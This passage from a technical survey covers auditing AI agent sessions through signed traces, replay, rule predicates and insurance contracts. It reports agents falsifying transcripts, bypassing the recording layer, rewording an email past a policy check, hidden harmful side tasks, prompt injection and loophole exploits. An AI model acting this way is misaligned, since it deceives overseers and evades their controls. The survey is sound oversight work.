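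The notary must also be honest, since anyone with its key could forge a session. Splitting its role among several organizations reduces that risk. Running it in a trusted execution environment does too, but made sessions about 12% slower. Both methods also assume that the AI company is honest, since they show what its server returned but not which model produced the response.

### What the record leaves out

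Hashes and signatures can't show that a record was true or complete when it was created. Nian and colleagues rank record integrity from unprotected to append-only, hash-chained and finally signed, but a trace full of false entries can still reach the top level. Hua and colleagues assume that the harness records tool calls accurately. Their scheme doesn't cover a provider that alters the harness, or an agent that hands work to another agent that isn't running the recording software.

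An agent can bypass the recording software if it has another route to the outside world. For example, an agent that can run programs and reach the internet could write a short script that contacts a payment service directly. Gupta argues that an agent cannot act undetected, because every valid tool call has to go through the layer that signs receipts, but this is true only if the agent has no such route.

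Agents control a computer by typing shell commands, and a harness can record these commands accurately without recording everything they did. Suppose an agent runs a script called "cleanup" that deletes 5,000 files and prints "done". The trace contains the command and the output, but not the names of the deleted files. An auditor would need the script and a list of the files before and after it ran. Hashes of the two states, as in Recourse's receipts, would show that something had changed, but the auditor couldn't tell what without a saved copy.

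The record of an agent passing work to a sub-agent is also easily lost. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows one agent fetching sensitive data, but not that a second agent had asked for it. An auditor with only this log would probably blame the wrong agent.

Missing intermediate steps can make an improper action look routine. In another example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the trace contains only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent was correcting a mistake or working around the check. More generally, a missing record may mean that a step didn't happen or that the harness didn't record it. Explicit entries for the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues regard the problem as open.

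The agent may also tamper with the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

An agent can't falsify a record that it can't write to. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) describes a separate ledger of safety checks. Only the code that carries out actions can write to it. If the agent's notes wrongly record a source as already verified, the software finds no matching entry in the ledger and runs the check.

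The ledger is a hash chain with a secret key mixed into every hash. An agent that gained access to the file couldn't add a valid entry without the key. But checking an entry requires the same key as writing one, so anyone who can check the ledger can also forge it. The design protects a provider against its agent. A customer who distrusts the provider needs digital signatures, which anyone can check without being able to produce them, and checkpoints that the provider can't take back.

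*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a scheme in which the software that runs the tools issues exactly one signed receipt per call, then compares the receipts with the agent's account of its work. The comparison reveals misreported results, such as when the agent reports five search results and the receipt lists three. It also reveals invented calls, which have no receipt, and omitted calls, whose receipts don't match anything in the account. Omitted calls can be detected only if they went through that software.

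Keeping this kind of record adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite measurements of Aegis, a system that pauses each tool call, checks it against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

### Records from the other side

If the provider is dishonest, keeping the agent away from the record doesn't help, because the provider controls the harness and the signing key. But the services the agent contacts can keep their own records. If the shop's order system signed its reply "return window closed", a false record 40 would contradict that reply, no matter when the provider changed the record. Signed receipts from the payment company would reveal a refund missing from the trace, and if the company numbered them consecutively, hiding one would leave a gap in the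 numbers.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose to make such records a standard part of how agents work. They submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The user's software, the agent and each service would all keep records, linked by a shared identifier. A service would log the request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. There are four types of record:

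| Type | What it covers | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, responses and approvals | The customer's request for a refund |
| Action | Tool calls, recorded where they take effect | The $480 payment |
| Delegation | Authority passed from one party to another | A sub-agent allowed to look up orders |
| Authorization transition | Changes in what the agent may do | A manager's waiver of the return window |

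Delegation records would fill in much of what traces now omit about sub-agents, since each one lists who delegated authority, to whom and within what limits. Important records would also go into a transparency log, an append-only public or shared list whose operator returns a receipt for each entry. Nobody could then deny that a record existed when it was logged.

The plan reduces privacy. Even if the log contains only hashes, an entry reveals that an interaction took place, and a shared identifier lets services connect one person's activities. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to connect those activities. They also acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the parties.

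The proposal is an early draft by two individuals, and the May 2026 version expired on November 19. *Notarized Agents* mentions another IETF draft, on signed receipts for access decisions. As of June 2026, no drafts from SCITT, the IETF's working group for transparency logs, covered AI agents' tool calls.

### When the provider withholds the record

Publishing a commitment doesn't force the provider to produce the data behind it. If the provider deletes the trace, the shop owner has a hash but no data to check it against. PeerReview would treat the provider as suspected for as long as it stayed silent, but a dispute over money has to end with a decision. Hua and colleagues give the provider three days to send the trace, which is long enough to rule out a slow connection as an excuse. If the provider misses the deadline, or sends a trace that doesn't match the published hashes or the user's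 signed checkpoint, the user is paid as if the verifier had found a violation.

An honest provider also loses if its disk fails, so it has to keep backups for as long as users can file claims. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months at least, because evidence of a fault may surface late.

The rule makes it pointless to destroy a trace just to avoid the payout. It doesn't help when the harness never recorded an action, because a trace that was incomplete from the beginning still matches its own checkpoints. It can also cost a provider less to lose the dispute than to reveal the trace. Suppose the refund trace also shows that the agent sent the shop's customer list to a stranger. If the provider withholds the trace, it pays the fixed payout for the refund and keeps the leak secret. The shop owner gets the money but has no reason to warn the customers.

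## Replaying the session with the recorded model responses

After checking a trace against the published hashes, an auditor must find out whether each step followed from the ones before it. The harness is ordinary software, so it should do the same thing whenever it gets the same input. Only the model and the tools are unpredictable, and the trace contains what they returned. The auditor can therefore rerun the harness with the stored responses, without calling the model or any tool.

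Programmers have long debugged software by recording every unpredictable input to a program and then rerunning it on the recording. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) extends this method to agents by treating the model's response as one more recorded input. The replay doesn't depend on why the model gave that response or whether it would give it again, so it also works for closed and retired models.

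### The procedure

The auditor needs the full contents of the trace and the exact version of the harness that the provider had promised to run. If the provider publishes a commitment to the harness's code before the session, it can't pick a more convenient version afterwards. Replay then works as follows:

1. Start the harness in the recorded starting state.
2. Let it run until it is about to call the model or a tool.
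3. Hash the full request and compare the hash with the one at this point in the trace.
4. If they match, give the harness the stored response instead of making the call.
5. When the harness has processed the response, compare its new state with the recorded one.
6. Repeat until the session ends, or stop at the first mismatch and note the record's number.

The hash has to cover everything in the request that could affect the response. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) hashes the system message, user messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format for a model call. For a tool call, the tool's name and arguments are enough.

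A lookup by hash alone can't distinguish identical requests. If an agent looks up the same order before and after refunding it, the two requests have the same hash but need different responses. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) instead count the calls to each tool, so the third call to a tool gets that tool's third stored response. Their software detects an extra or missing call, but not when two calls to different tools swap places. An audit should check both the position and the hash of each call.

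In the refund case, suppose that the promised harness applies the return rule correctly, but the provider ran a carelessly modified copy that day. The trace contains no manager's waiver. The auditor replays it with the promised version:

| Record | What happens in the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | The harness repeats its earlier steps with stored responses | Match |
| 40 | The harness requests the order lookup and receives the stored "return window closed" | Match |
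| 41 | The harness applies the return rule and computes "not eligible", but the trace has "eligible" | Mismatch, stop |
| 42–64 | Nothing | Not reached |

The auditor now knows that record 41 doesn't follow from record 40, and has neither called a model nor paid another $480.

After the mismatch, the next request to the model would contain "not eligible", and the trace has no response to that request, so replay can't show whether the model would have issued the refund anyway. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) applies the same limit to comparisons between policies, and counts a replay as supported only if the recorded outputs cover everything the alternative decision depends on. Finding out what the model would have done requires new model calls. Shah's software makes them, rerunning a session many times from a chosen step to estimate how much that step affected the outcome.

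### What to rerun and what to store

Replay checks only the software it reruns. If the eligibility check were a separate tool, "eligible" would be a stored tool result, and the replay would reuse it without checking it.

An experiment by Chawla and Koul illustrates this. They made 192 small changes to the code of six tools with safety checks, such as a cap on refunds, and tried to detect the changes from recorded sessions. Replay with stored tool results detected none of them, because the tools' code never ran. When they actually ran the tools and reused only the recorded model response that led to the call, they detected 51, including every change that would have let the recorded harmful action through. An auditor should therefore rerun as much of the provider's own software as possible and use the trace only for responses from outside that software. Any tool that changes things should run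 in a test environment.

The rerun part should also include the code that interprets the model's text. In Khatchadourian's financial tests, the harness entered "quarantine" for a faulty data record whenever it couldn't find a permitted decision in the model's response. The retained records don't distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions, so the agent's three matching decisions to quarantine the negative trade price may not all have come from the model. An auditor with the raw responses could check by rerunning the interpreting code.

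A trace that contains only hashes can't be replayed, because the harness needs the actual text. Storing that text makes it harder to protect customers' privacy. The records also need to be linked. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) had a language model audit 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. When the files were sorted by stage and linked, the auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were unsorted and unlinked, it found 43% of the evidence, and no decisions could be replayed.

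### Strict and permissive replay

In Nakajima's system, ActiveGraph, an agent consists of small routines that react to new events in an append-only log, sometimes by calling a model, and write their results back as further events. ActiveGraph rebuilds the agent's current state from these events whenever it loads a run, a design called event sourcing.

The routines must not read the clock, draw random numbers or create random identifiers on their own. They may contact the outside world only through recorded model and tool calls, and they must not depend on shared data that changes between runs. Nothing enforces these rules in advance, but a violation can show up when someone replays the log.

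ActiveGraph has two replay modes. Permissive replay, the default, loads events directly from the log and makes a new model call if a request has changed. Strict replay runs the routines again, compares each new event with the recorded one and stops with an error at the first difference. In the refund case, permissive replay would load the false "eligible" without reporting an error, so an auditor needs strict replay.

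A routine that reads the current date passes a strict replay on the same day as the original run but may fail a day later. Nakajima therefore goes slightly too far in treating a successful strict replay as proof that the run is reproducible.

The bundled demonstration researches three companies and produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Nakajima ran it twice and got byte-identical logs, but both runs used responses prepared in advance, so they did little to test recording a live model. Chawla and Koul's main test has the same limitation. It found no differences in 20 replays of six short incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number, but the models in all six were simulated.

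### NovaFabric's replay modes

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, did test replay on recordings of real model calls. NovaFabric is an open-source recorder for agent sessions. It had four replay modes in September 2026, but a technical report from October, also by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, gives two of them new meanings and adds a fifth:

| Mode | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
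| Exact | Runs the same model and tools again under the original conditions | Reports whether the recording meets the conditions for an exact rerun |
| Mocked | Reruns the agent's software with stored model responses but live tools | Also uses stored results for supported tools |
| Semantic | Runs a model, possibly a different one, and compares the meaning of the responses | Scores the recorded responses by text similarity |
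| Forensic | Displays the record and runs nothing | Unchanged |
| Intervention | – | Reruns the session with a changed response (experimental) |

Only the mocked mode provides the kind of replay an auditor needs. In the September version, the exact and semantic modes were forms of re-execution and had all of its problems.

The September tests replayed ten sessions of an agent that decides whether software is ready for release. None of the replays called a live model, but only two finished within five minutes. The other eight got stuck trying to reach other machines over the network, because NovaFabric could not substitute stored tool results. Its replay reports still counted the tool calls as served from storage. Seyedkazemi Ardebili corrected that count, but in September the forensic mode still had a similar false count of model calls.

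The October version stores and returns results for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and for some other tools. By default, a replay now fails if the agent makes a call with no stored response, or if a stored response remains unused at the end. In an audit, an unused response reveals that the recorded session included a call the promised software doesn't make. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the ten-session test with these changes, so it is unclear how many of the eight failures they fix.

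### The replay theorem

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, prove that replay reproduces a session under certain conditions. They describe a session by three things: a contract *C* that sets out what the agent may do, a trace *T*, and a replay context *R*. The context contains the software versions, policies, tool definitions, random seeds and captured outside inputs. According to the theorem, replaying *T* in its recorded order gives the same final result and the same lasting changes as the original session, provided that:

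- the record is well-formed and passes the validity checks, which cover signatures, the hash chain, the permission for each action and consistency with *R*;
- the software is deterministic, so the same state and inputs always lead to the same next state;
- each step has declared everything it depends on.

The proof is by induction. Let *s*ₖ be the state after step *k*, *x*ₖ the recorded inputs to step *k*, and δ the software's rule for computing the next state. Then

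*s*ₖ₊₁ = δ(*s*ₖ, *x*ₖ₊₁).

The original session and the replay start in the same state. If they agree after step *k*, they also agree after step *k* + 1, because the rule and the inputs are the same.

This argument fails if a step reads anything that *x* doesn't include, so it depends mostly on the condition about declared dependencies. A program can check signatures and hashes, but it can't detect from the trace alone that a step read something undeclared. Rhodes and Kang give an example in which a step reads a hidden value, every validity check succeeds, and the replay still differs from the original session. They include the probability of such an omission, ε_dep, in their limit on how often an invalid session can pass as valid. They don't estimate ε_dep, and cryptography can't reduce it, because it depends on how thoroughly the developers recorded the harness's inputs.

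Rhodes and Kang's prototype rejected every trace in which they had replaced, reordered or deleted events, or bypassed the permission check, in 10,000 trials of each type of attack. It added about 2.7 milliseconds per session. These trials tested the validity checks. The theorem remains untested, and the researchers left a test of replay over a 30-day archive to a later paper.

### Hidden inputs

The clock is a common hidden input. Suppose the harness itself uses today's date to check whether a 30-day return window is still open. A refund on day 29 is proper, but a replay a week later would compute "not eligible" and report a mismatch. The harness has to record the time it read, and the replay has to use that time.

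A known seed determines the sequence of random numbers a program produces, but the auditor also has to know how many numbers the program had already drawn at each step. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports this problem with archived sessions from AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday apps. One of the paper's replay methods resets the seed before every recorded interaction. The paper describes this as a controlled change to the conditions, not as a reconstruction of what the original software did.

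A harness may send two lookups concurrently and add the results to the model's input in order of arrival. If they arrive in the other order during the replay, the next request has a different hash from the recorded one. Recording the order of arrival solves this within one process. Chronicle doesn't capture parallel tool calls, and Nakajima leaves open how to order events when several machines write to the same log.

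An updated library can change a request without changing its meaning, for example by listing the same fields in a different order. Khatchadourian recommends removing such differences before comparing requests, but deciding field by field what to remove, so that a changed account number still counts as a difference. Old logs can also become unreadable when developers change the event format, so the provider has to archive the harness and its libraries along with the trace.

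Tools have state of their own, such as the contents of a database. An auditor has to restore that state before running a tool again, but not when using stored results. Restoring it can work very well in a closed environment. *The Replay Gap* (2026) repeated 11,702 recorded actions in fresh containers (isolated copies of a software environment), and only one gave a different return code, the number that shows whether a program succeeded. The test didn't compare the full outputs. A shop's live order database is much harder to restore than a container.

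A mismatch may therefore mean that someone altered the record or ran different software, or only that the harness read something nobody recorded. A dishonest provider can always suggest that an unrecorded input was the cause. Since the provider chooses the harness and decides what it records, a contract could reasonably count any unexplained mismatch against the provider.

### When everything matches

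A provider can fabricate a session that replays perfectly by writing a model response by hand, feeding it to the genuine harness and recording what follows. The replay succeeds because every later step does follow from the invented response. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) therefore separates replay fidelity from capture fidelity, which is whether the record preserves what actually ran. Notarized connections and signed receipts help with capture fidelity, but testing whether a response came from the named model requires separate methods. The AI company's own copy of a response can also provide outside evidence. *Hearsay* (2026) retrieved such copies for 708 model calls and compared them byte for byte with its own proxy's logs.

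Replay also does not check whether the data returned by tools is accurate. If the shop's database wrongly listed the return window as open, the harness would correctly compute "eligible" from that data, and the whole replay would still match the recording.

A match also doesn't mean that the decision was good. If a customer's invented story leads the model to issue a refund, the trace still replays without a mismatch. The replay also can't reveal an error in the harness version the provider committed to. If that version turns "return window closed" into "eligible", the replay will do the same, and record 41 will match. To find that error, the auditor has to compare the trace with the shop's return rule instead of the provider's software.

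## Checking recorded actions against written rules

If the agent's prohibited actions were written down before the session, an auditor can check a disputed action by comparing the trace with those rules, without asking why the model took it. This check is useful because a forbidden action often causes no error when it happens. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in τ-bench, a common test for customer-service agents, carry out any correctly formatted request, even if the company's policy forbids it. A forbidden cancellation then looks as normal in the log as a permitted one.

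### A rule written as a program

A predicate is a rule written as a program that reads a trace and returns "satisfied" or "violated". Hua and colleagues write it as φ(*T*; θ), where *T* is the trace and θ is the set of parameters that fit a general rule to one provider's tools. The same trace and parameters always give the same verdict, so both sides can run the program and should get the same result.

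For the refund agent, the rule could be "no refund unless an earlier lookup shows the order eligible". The parameters are the names of the refund and lookup tools and the result that counts as eligible, "return window open". The program works as follows:

1. Find every payment by the refund tool and note the order number.
2. Search the earlier records for a lookup of the same order that returned "return window open".
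3. If a payment has no such lookup, return "violated" and the payment's record number. Otherwise, return "satisfied".

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write such rules in a temporal logic, which an existing program can check without new code for each rule. In that notation, the refund rule is

□ ∀*o* (refund(*o*) → ◆ eligible(*o*)).

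Here □ means "at every point in the trace", ∀*o* means "for every order *o*", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier point". In the disputed session, the rule fails at record 43, where the agent paid out $480 even though the only lookup of that order, in record 40, had returned "return window closed".

The verdict depends on what the rule accepts as proof that the order was eligible:

| Accepted proof | Verdict on the $480 refund |
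|---|---|
| The lookup tool's result | Violated |
| The harness's own mark in record 41 | Satisfied |
| The lookup tool's result, or a manager's waiver in the trace | Satisfied if record 12 holds a waiver |
| The words "return window open" anywhere in the trace | Satisfied if the customer typed them |

A rule that relies on the harness's mark repeats the harness's mistake, but one that accepts the words from any source is open to attack. Kekatos and colleagues tested how easily such attacks succeed, using recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent. One of their rules allowed bank transfers only to payees that had already appeared in the account data. When they planted a single line that named the attacker and was formatted like account data, the rule passed 94% of the 403 banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule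 to accept only answers to lookups that the agent itself had made. The planted line never worked against the new rule, which still caught as many of the original attacks. This defence fails if the attacker can tamper with the tool that answers the lookup.

### What a rule can cover

Kekatos and colleagues divide rules into four classes according to the evidence they need. The examples here are for the refund agent:

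| Class | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | No refund above $500 | The amount |
| Link to earlier records | No refund without a lookup that shows the order eligible | Order numbers and lookup results |
| Time limit | A manager's waiver expires after 24 hours | Reliable timestamps |
| Meaning of text | No misleading messages to customers | An interpretation of the message, which a predicate can't supply |

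Many safety checks look only at single actions and miss violations that build up over several steps. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day are each within the $100 limit but together exceed the daily limit by $20. In another example, an insurer must refer any customer with past losses above $250,000 to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000 in losses and is not repeated when a later document adds $75,000. Kurady and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole trace and recomputing totals from the original entries. A check that reads one session at a time would still miss the daily-limit violation if each purchase took place in a separate session.

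Some rules can also stop an action before it happens. In *AgentLTL*, by Elkoussy and Perez (2026), the software adds each proposed tool call to the trace so far and blocks the call if it would break a rule. The refund rule can be enforced this way because the lookup has to come first. A rule that every opened file must eventually be closed can't, since the agent could still close the file before the session ends. A provider can use the refund rule to block payments that break it, and an auditor can later use the same rule to show that the provider failed to block one.

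### Verifiable agent insurance

In Hua and colleagues' verifiable agent insurance scheme, the provider promises that its agent won't break a certain rule, and a customer who proves a violation receives a fixed payout. Each promise consists of a predicate φ that expresses the rule, its parameters θ, the payout *p* and a reserve that must initially hold at least *p*. A smart contract holds the reserve and records the payout amount and the hashes of φ and θ, so the provider can't quietly change the rule after a dispute begins.

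The prototype has five adjustable predicates. They require permission before destructive actions, keep actions within a permitted scope, restrict payments to approved merchants and amounts, restrict who can receive data, and limit how often or how much an agent may act.

Suppose the refund provider registers its rule with a payout of $500 and a reserve of $5,000. The dispute would run like this:

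1. Before the session, the provider registers the shop owner's payout address and the public key for the session's checkpoints.
2. During the session, the owner receives signed checkpoints. Before each tool call, the recording software also signs an announcement, and it makes the call only after the owner's software has stored the announcement. The provider therefore can't run a call and then leave it out of the trace.
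3. The owner notices the refund, names the broken promise, attaches the latest checkpoint and deposits a bond. The contract sets aside $500 from the reserve.
4. The provider has three days to send the trace and the parameters to an independent verifier.
5. The verifier compares them with the published hashes and the owner's checkpoint, runs the predicate and reports the verdict to the contract.

The contract then settles the claim:

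| Result | The $500 | The owner's bond |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke the rule | Goes to the owner | Returned |
| The agent kept the rule | Returns to the reserve | Goes to the provider |
| The trace is late or doesn't match the hashes | Goes to the owner | Returned |
| The registered predicate is missing or crashes | Goes to the owner | Returned |
| The verifier gives no verdict for over ten days and the owner withdraws | Returns to the reserve | Returned |

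Each promise can pay out at most once per session. If the reserve is too low, the claim waits until more money arrives. The payout doesn't depend on the loss, so the owner would receive $500 even for a wrongful refund of $20. This makes verdicts simpler than in Recourse, which calculates the remaining damage, but the compensation can be far too high or too low. Customers may also provoke a violation on purpose. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should keep its rules whatever a customer tells it.

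The scheme relies on an honest, punctual verifier. Hua and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead submit a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its data, but they haven't built this. The scheme also relies on accurate records. If record 40 falsely listed the return window as open, the predicate would return "satisfied" and the owner would lose the bond.

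Hua and colleagues filed 16 claims on Base's public network to test the whole process. In two of them, the agent had written a file outside its permitted folder, and the provider had deleted the record before publishing any hashes. Of those two claims, only the one with a signed checkpoint succeeded.

The scheme adds little delay or expense. Recording adds less than 20 milliseconds to a tool call, or less than 80 with signed checkpoints. Blockchain fees for recording a session are under one cent, and filing a claim costs about half a cent. The verifier takes about 0.3 seconds to check a trace of 10,000 records.

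### How many violations the rules caught

Hua and colleagues tested their predicates on three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, every successful attack counted as a violation. τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench, has 164 airline and retail tasks in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. ClawsBench sets office tasks, such as sharing files and managing email, and the researchers used 60 of them. They also changed the harnesses of τ³-bench and ClawsBench to produce more structured records and repeated the check:

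| Benchmark and model | Runs with violations | Detected, original harness | Detected, structured records | False alarms, original harness | False alarms, structured records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | Not tested | 7 of 97 | Not tested |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 91.9% | Not tested | 9 of 97 | Not tested |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
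| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 6.7% | 7.4% |

The totals combine very different results. AgentDojo supplies 60% of the violating runs and raises the average. On τ³-bench, which is much closer to the refund case, the rules caught only 18% of violating runs with the original harness and 60% with structured records. All 115 additional detections came from τ³-bench, and the 79.8% total reuses AgentDojo's original results.

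AgentDojo was also easier because the researchers knew the attacks. One of their rules forbids messages containing the phishing link used in an attack, and a provider couldn't have written that rule in advance. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules, such as requiring prior approval for payments, to AgentDojo runs of another model, GPT-4o. These rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

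For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, three language models labelled every run, and the majority decided whether it contained a violation. Two people then checked 30 runs from each benchmark, and their agreed labels matched the majority on 27 τ³-bench runs and 24 ClawsBench runs. They found five violations in the ClawsBench sample, of which the models had found only one. The true number of violations on ClawsBench is therefore probably higher than eight. Even if the labels were correct, a detection rate based on three detected runs would be weak evidence.

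A run counted as detected if the rules flagged at least one violation, even if they missed others. In 44 of the 49 τ³-bench runs detected with the original harness, the broken rule was among those the labelling models had identified. In the other five, a customer might have received a payout for the wrong reason.

### Consent given in plain language

Most of the missed violations on τ³-bench involved the customer's consent, which the policy requires the agent to get before changing a booking. Customers gave consent in ordinary sentences such as "yes, go ahead". A predicate can't reliably be used to determine which action such a sentence approves, or therefore to distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones.

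Hua and colleagues therefore gave the agent a tool for requesting approval of an exact call, and edited three sentences of the policy to explain the new tools. A change by the agent without a matching approval record became a clear violation. Rules that checked these records detected violations in 136 runs, and rules that checked the recorded reason for a cancellation detected them in 14 runs.

The need for such records also explains the high rate of false alarms that Kekatos and colleagues found. On banking tasks, their rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. None of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs contains an approval, because the user speaks only once, at the start, so a rule that requires approval for payments flags every payment. In τ-bench, by contrast, the customer gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs, but only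 in prose.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every record, including the time, the recipient, the approval's identifier and the state before and after the action. The harness has this information when it calls a tool, so recording it would take little extra work. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes also recording whether the approval could have stopped the action. An approval that someone imports into the log after a payment is much weaker evidence than one the harness had to wait for.

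Better records can turn a subjective rule into an objective one. Hua and colleagues call a rule objective if a program can verify it, such as "never send money to account 183509", and subjective if it needs interpretation, such as "never send money to people I don't like". A rule about consent that would otherwise require interpreting the conversation becomes objective if the harness records each approval. But 81 of the runs still missed on τ³-bench depended on whether what the agent told the customer came from the customer or the tools, and 17 depended on whether the agent could handle a request at all. Checking either would require a trusted interpretation of the conversation.

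Predicates can catch violations in some real incidents but not in others. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Checking the payment against a cap would have identified the violation without anyone working out why the agent did it. Another agent reportedly published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and no predicate could have determined whether the article was defamatory.

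### Rules read too literally

Structured records didn't reduce false alarms. Of the 22 that remained, 15 happened because the user had authorized a recipient only in free text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gives her address. The rule flags the email because the address isn't in the structured list of permitted recipients.

In the other seven cases, the rule was stricter than a sensible reading of the policy. ClawsBench requires agents to read a file before sharing it outside the company, to avoid accidental leaks. One agent shared a file without opening it, but the user had named both the file and the recipient. Another policy requires the agent to change its approach after more than three identical requests, to avoid getting stuck in a loop. The predicate counted every repeated request, including those from an agent that reread a document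 before and after editing it. The labelling models called this a false alarm, but the human checkers considered it a violation, so even the error count depends on how people read the policy.

False alarms cost the provider money, because the contract pays out on any "violated" verdict. A provider can protect itself by promising only narrow rules that its agent is very unlikely to break by accident. A large reserve behind a trivial rule protects customers very little, so they should read what the provider of an insured agent has promised.

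### Rules written after the session

A company may want to test old sessions against a new rule. For example, if the shop discovers that its agent once emailed a stranger, it may want to know whether this happened before. Predicates can check old traces only if the relevant facts are in structured fields. A language model can read the unstructured parts, but rereading thousands of long traces for every new rule is expensive.

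*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model, Gemma-4-12B, to read each trace once and write a ledger, a short factual account of the agent's actions. The model writes the ledger without access to the rules that will be checked later, and is instructed not to judge. For each new rule, a second call to the same model reads only the ledger and gives a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Neither step requires running the agent's own model.

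They tested this on 900 traces, 300 each from τ-bench, its telecom version τ²-bench and SHADE-Arena, where some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task. The results are AUC scores. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violating trace gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant one, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Rules tested | Ledger | Full trace, same model | Full trace, larger model | List made by a script |
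|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, one action | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| SHADE-Arena, reworded | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| SHADE-Arena, several facts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| τ-bench, one action | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| τ-bench, reworded | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| τ-bench, several facts | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| τ²-bench, one action | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
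| τ²-bench, reworded | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The reworded rules describe an action without naming the tool. With the same model, the ledger did at least about as well as the full trace on all eight sets, and significantly better on four. A simple script that lists tool calls with their amounts and recipients did best on single-action rules when the logs included each call's arguments. The τ-bench comparison favours the script because the models couldn't see the tool calls in half the traces. But the script was no better than guessing on τ-bench rules that combine several facts.

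An auditor needs to know how many violations a method catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms, which an AUC doesn't show. With thresholds set to keep false alarms at or below 10%, the ledger caught 60% of violations of SHADE-Arena's combined rules, compared with 45% for the larger model reading full traces and 6% for the small one. A 60% catch rate is good enough for choosing traces to inspect more closely, but too low to clear a provider.

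Checking a SHADE-Arena trace against eight rules took about 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including those used to write it, and 240,000 without one. The ledger saved tokens from the second rule on.

Summarizing actions in a ledger loses evidence. In a check of 611 actions, only 71% of ledger entries kept the recipient, amount or file together with the action. A more rigid ledger format once merged ten purchases into one line and dropped the amount needed to check a spending rule. Long outputs cause larger losses. On computer-use tasks, where the evidence is often in files and command outputs, the ledger scored 0.77 and the full trace 0.90. The ledger also did worse on rules about the content of messages.

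Some ledgers did not record who had acted. In τ²-bench, customers can change settings on their own phones. When a ledger recorded that roaming had changed but not that the customer had changed it, the reader blamed the agent in 12 of 14 cases.

Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original traces and leaving serious decisions to a person who reads them. Their scheme is better suited to finding similar cases than to deciding payouts, because a second model could write a different ledger, whereas a predicate returns the same result every time. It would also be unfair to take a provider's bond for breaking a rule that didn't exist at the time.

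### Keeping the rule and defeating its purpose

An agent can comply with the refund rule and still make a refund that the rule is meant to prevent. If it can also edit orders, it can change the delivery date, look up the order again, get "return window open" and pay out the $480. Every record is genuine, and the predicate returns "satisfied".

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports similar gaps in τ²-bench's airline policy. Customers with the cheapest tickets may not change their flights, but they may upgrade to a better cabin, and customers in better cabins may change flights. The policy doesn't address whether an agent may upgrade a ticket and then change the flight, or cancel a booking and make a new one with the desired flight. Cao counted 15 such gaps in the airline policy and two in the retail policy.

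These gaps also make benchmark labels less reliable. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on them, and three models succeeded on 37% of attempts at those tasks, compared with 51% on the others. τ³-bench later revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. It gave opposite answers to two tasks about the same upgrade clause. One of Hua and colleagues' false alarms came from a similar gap, because the policy doesn't specify what happens to free checked bags when a passenger moves to a cheaper cabin.

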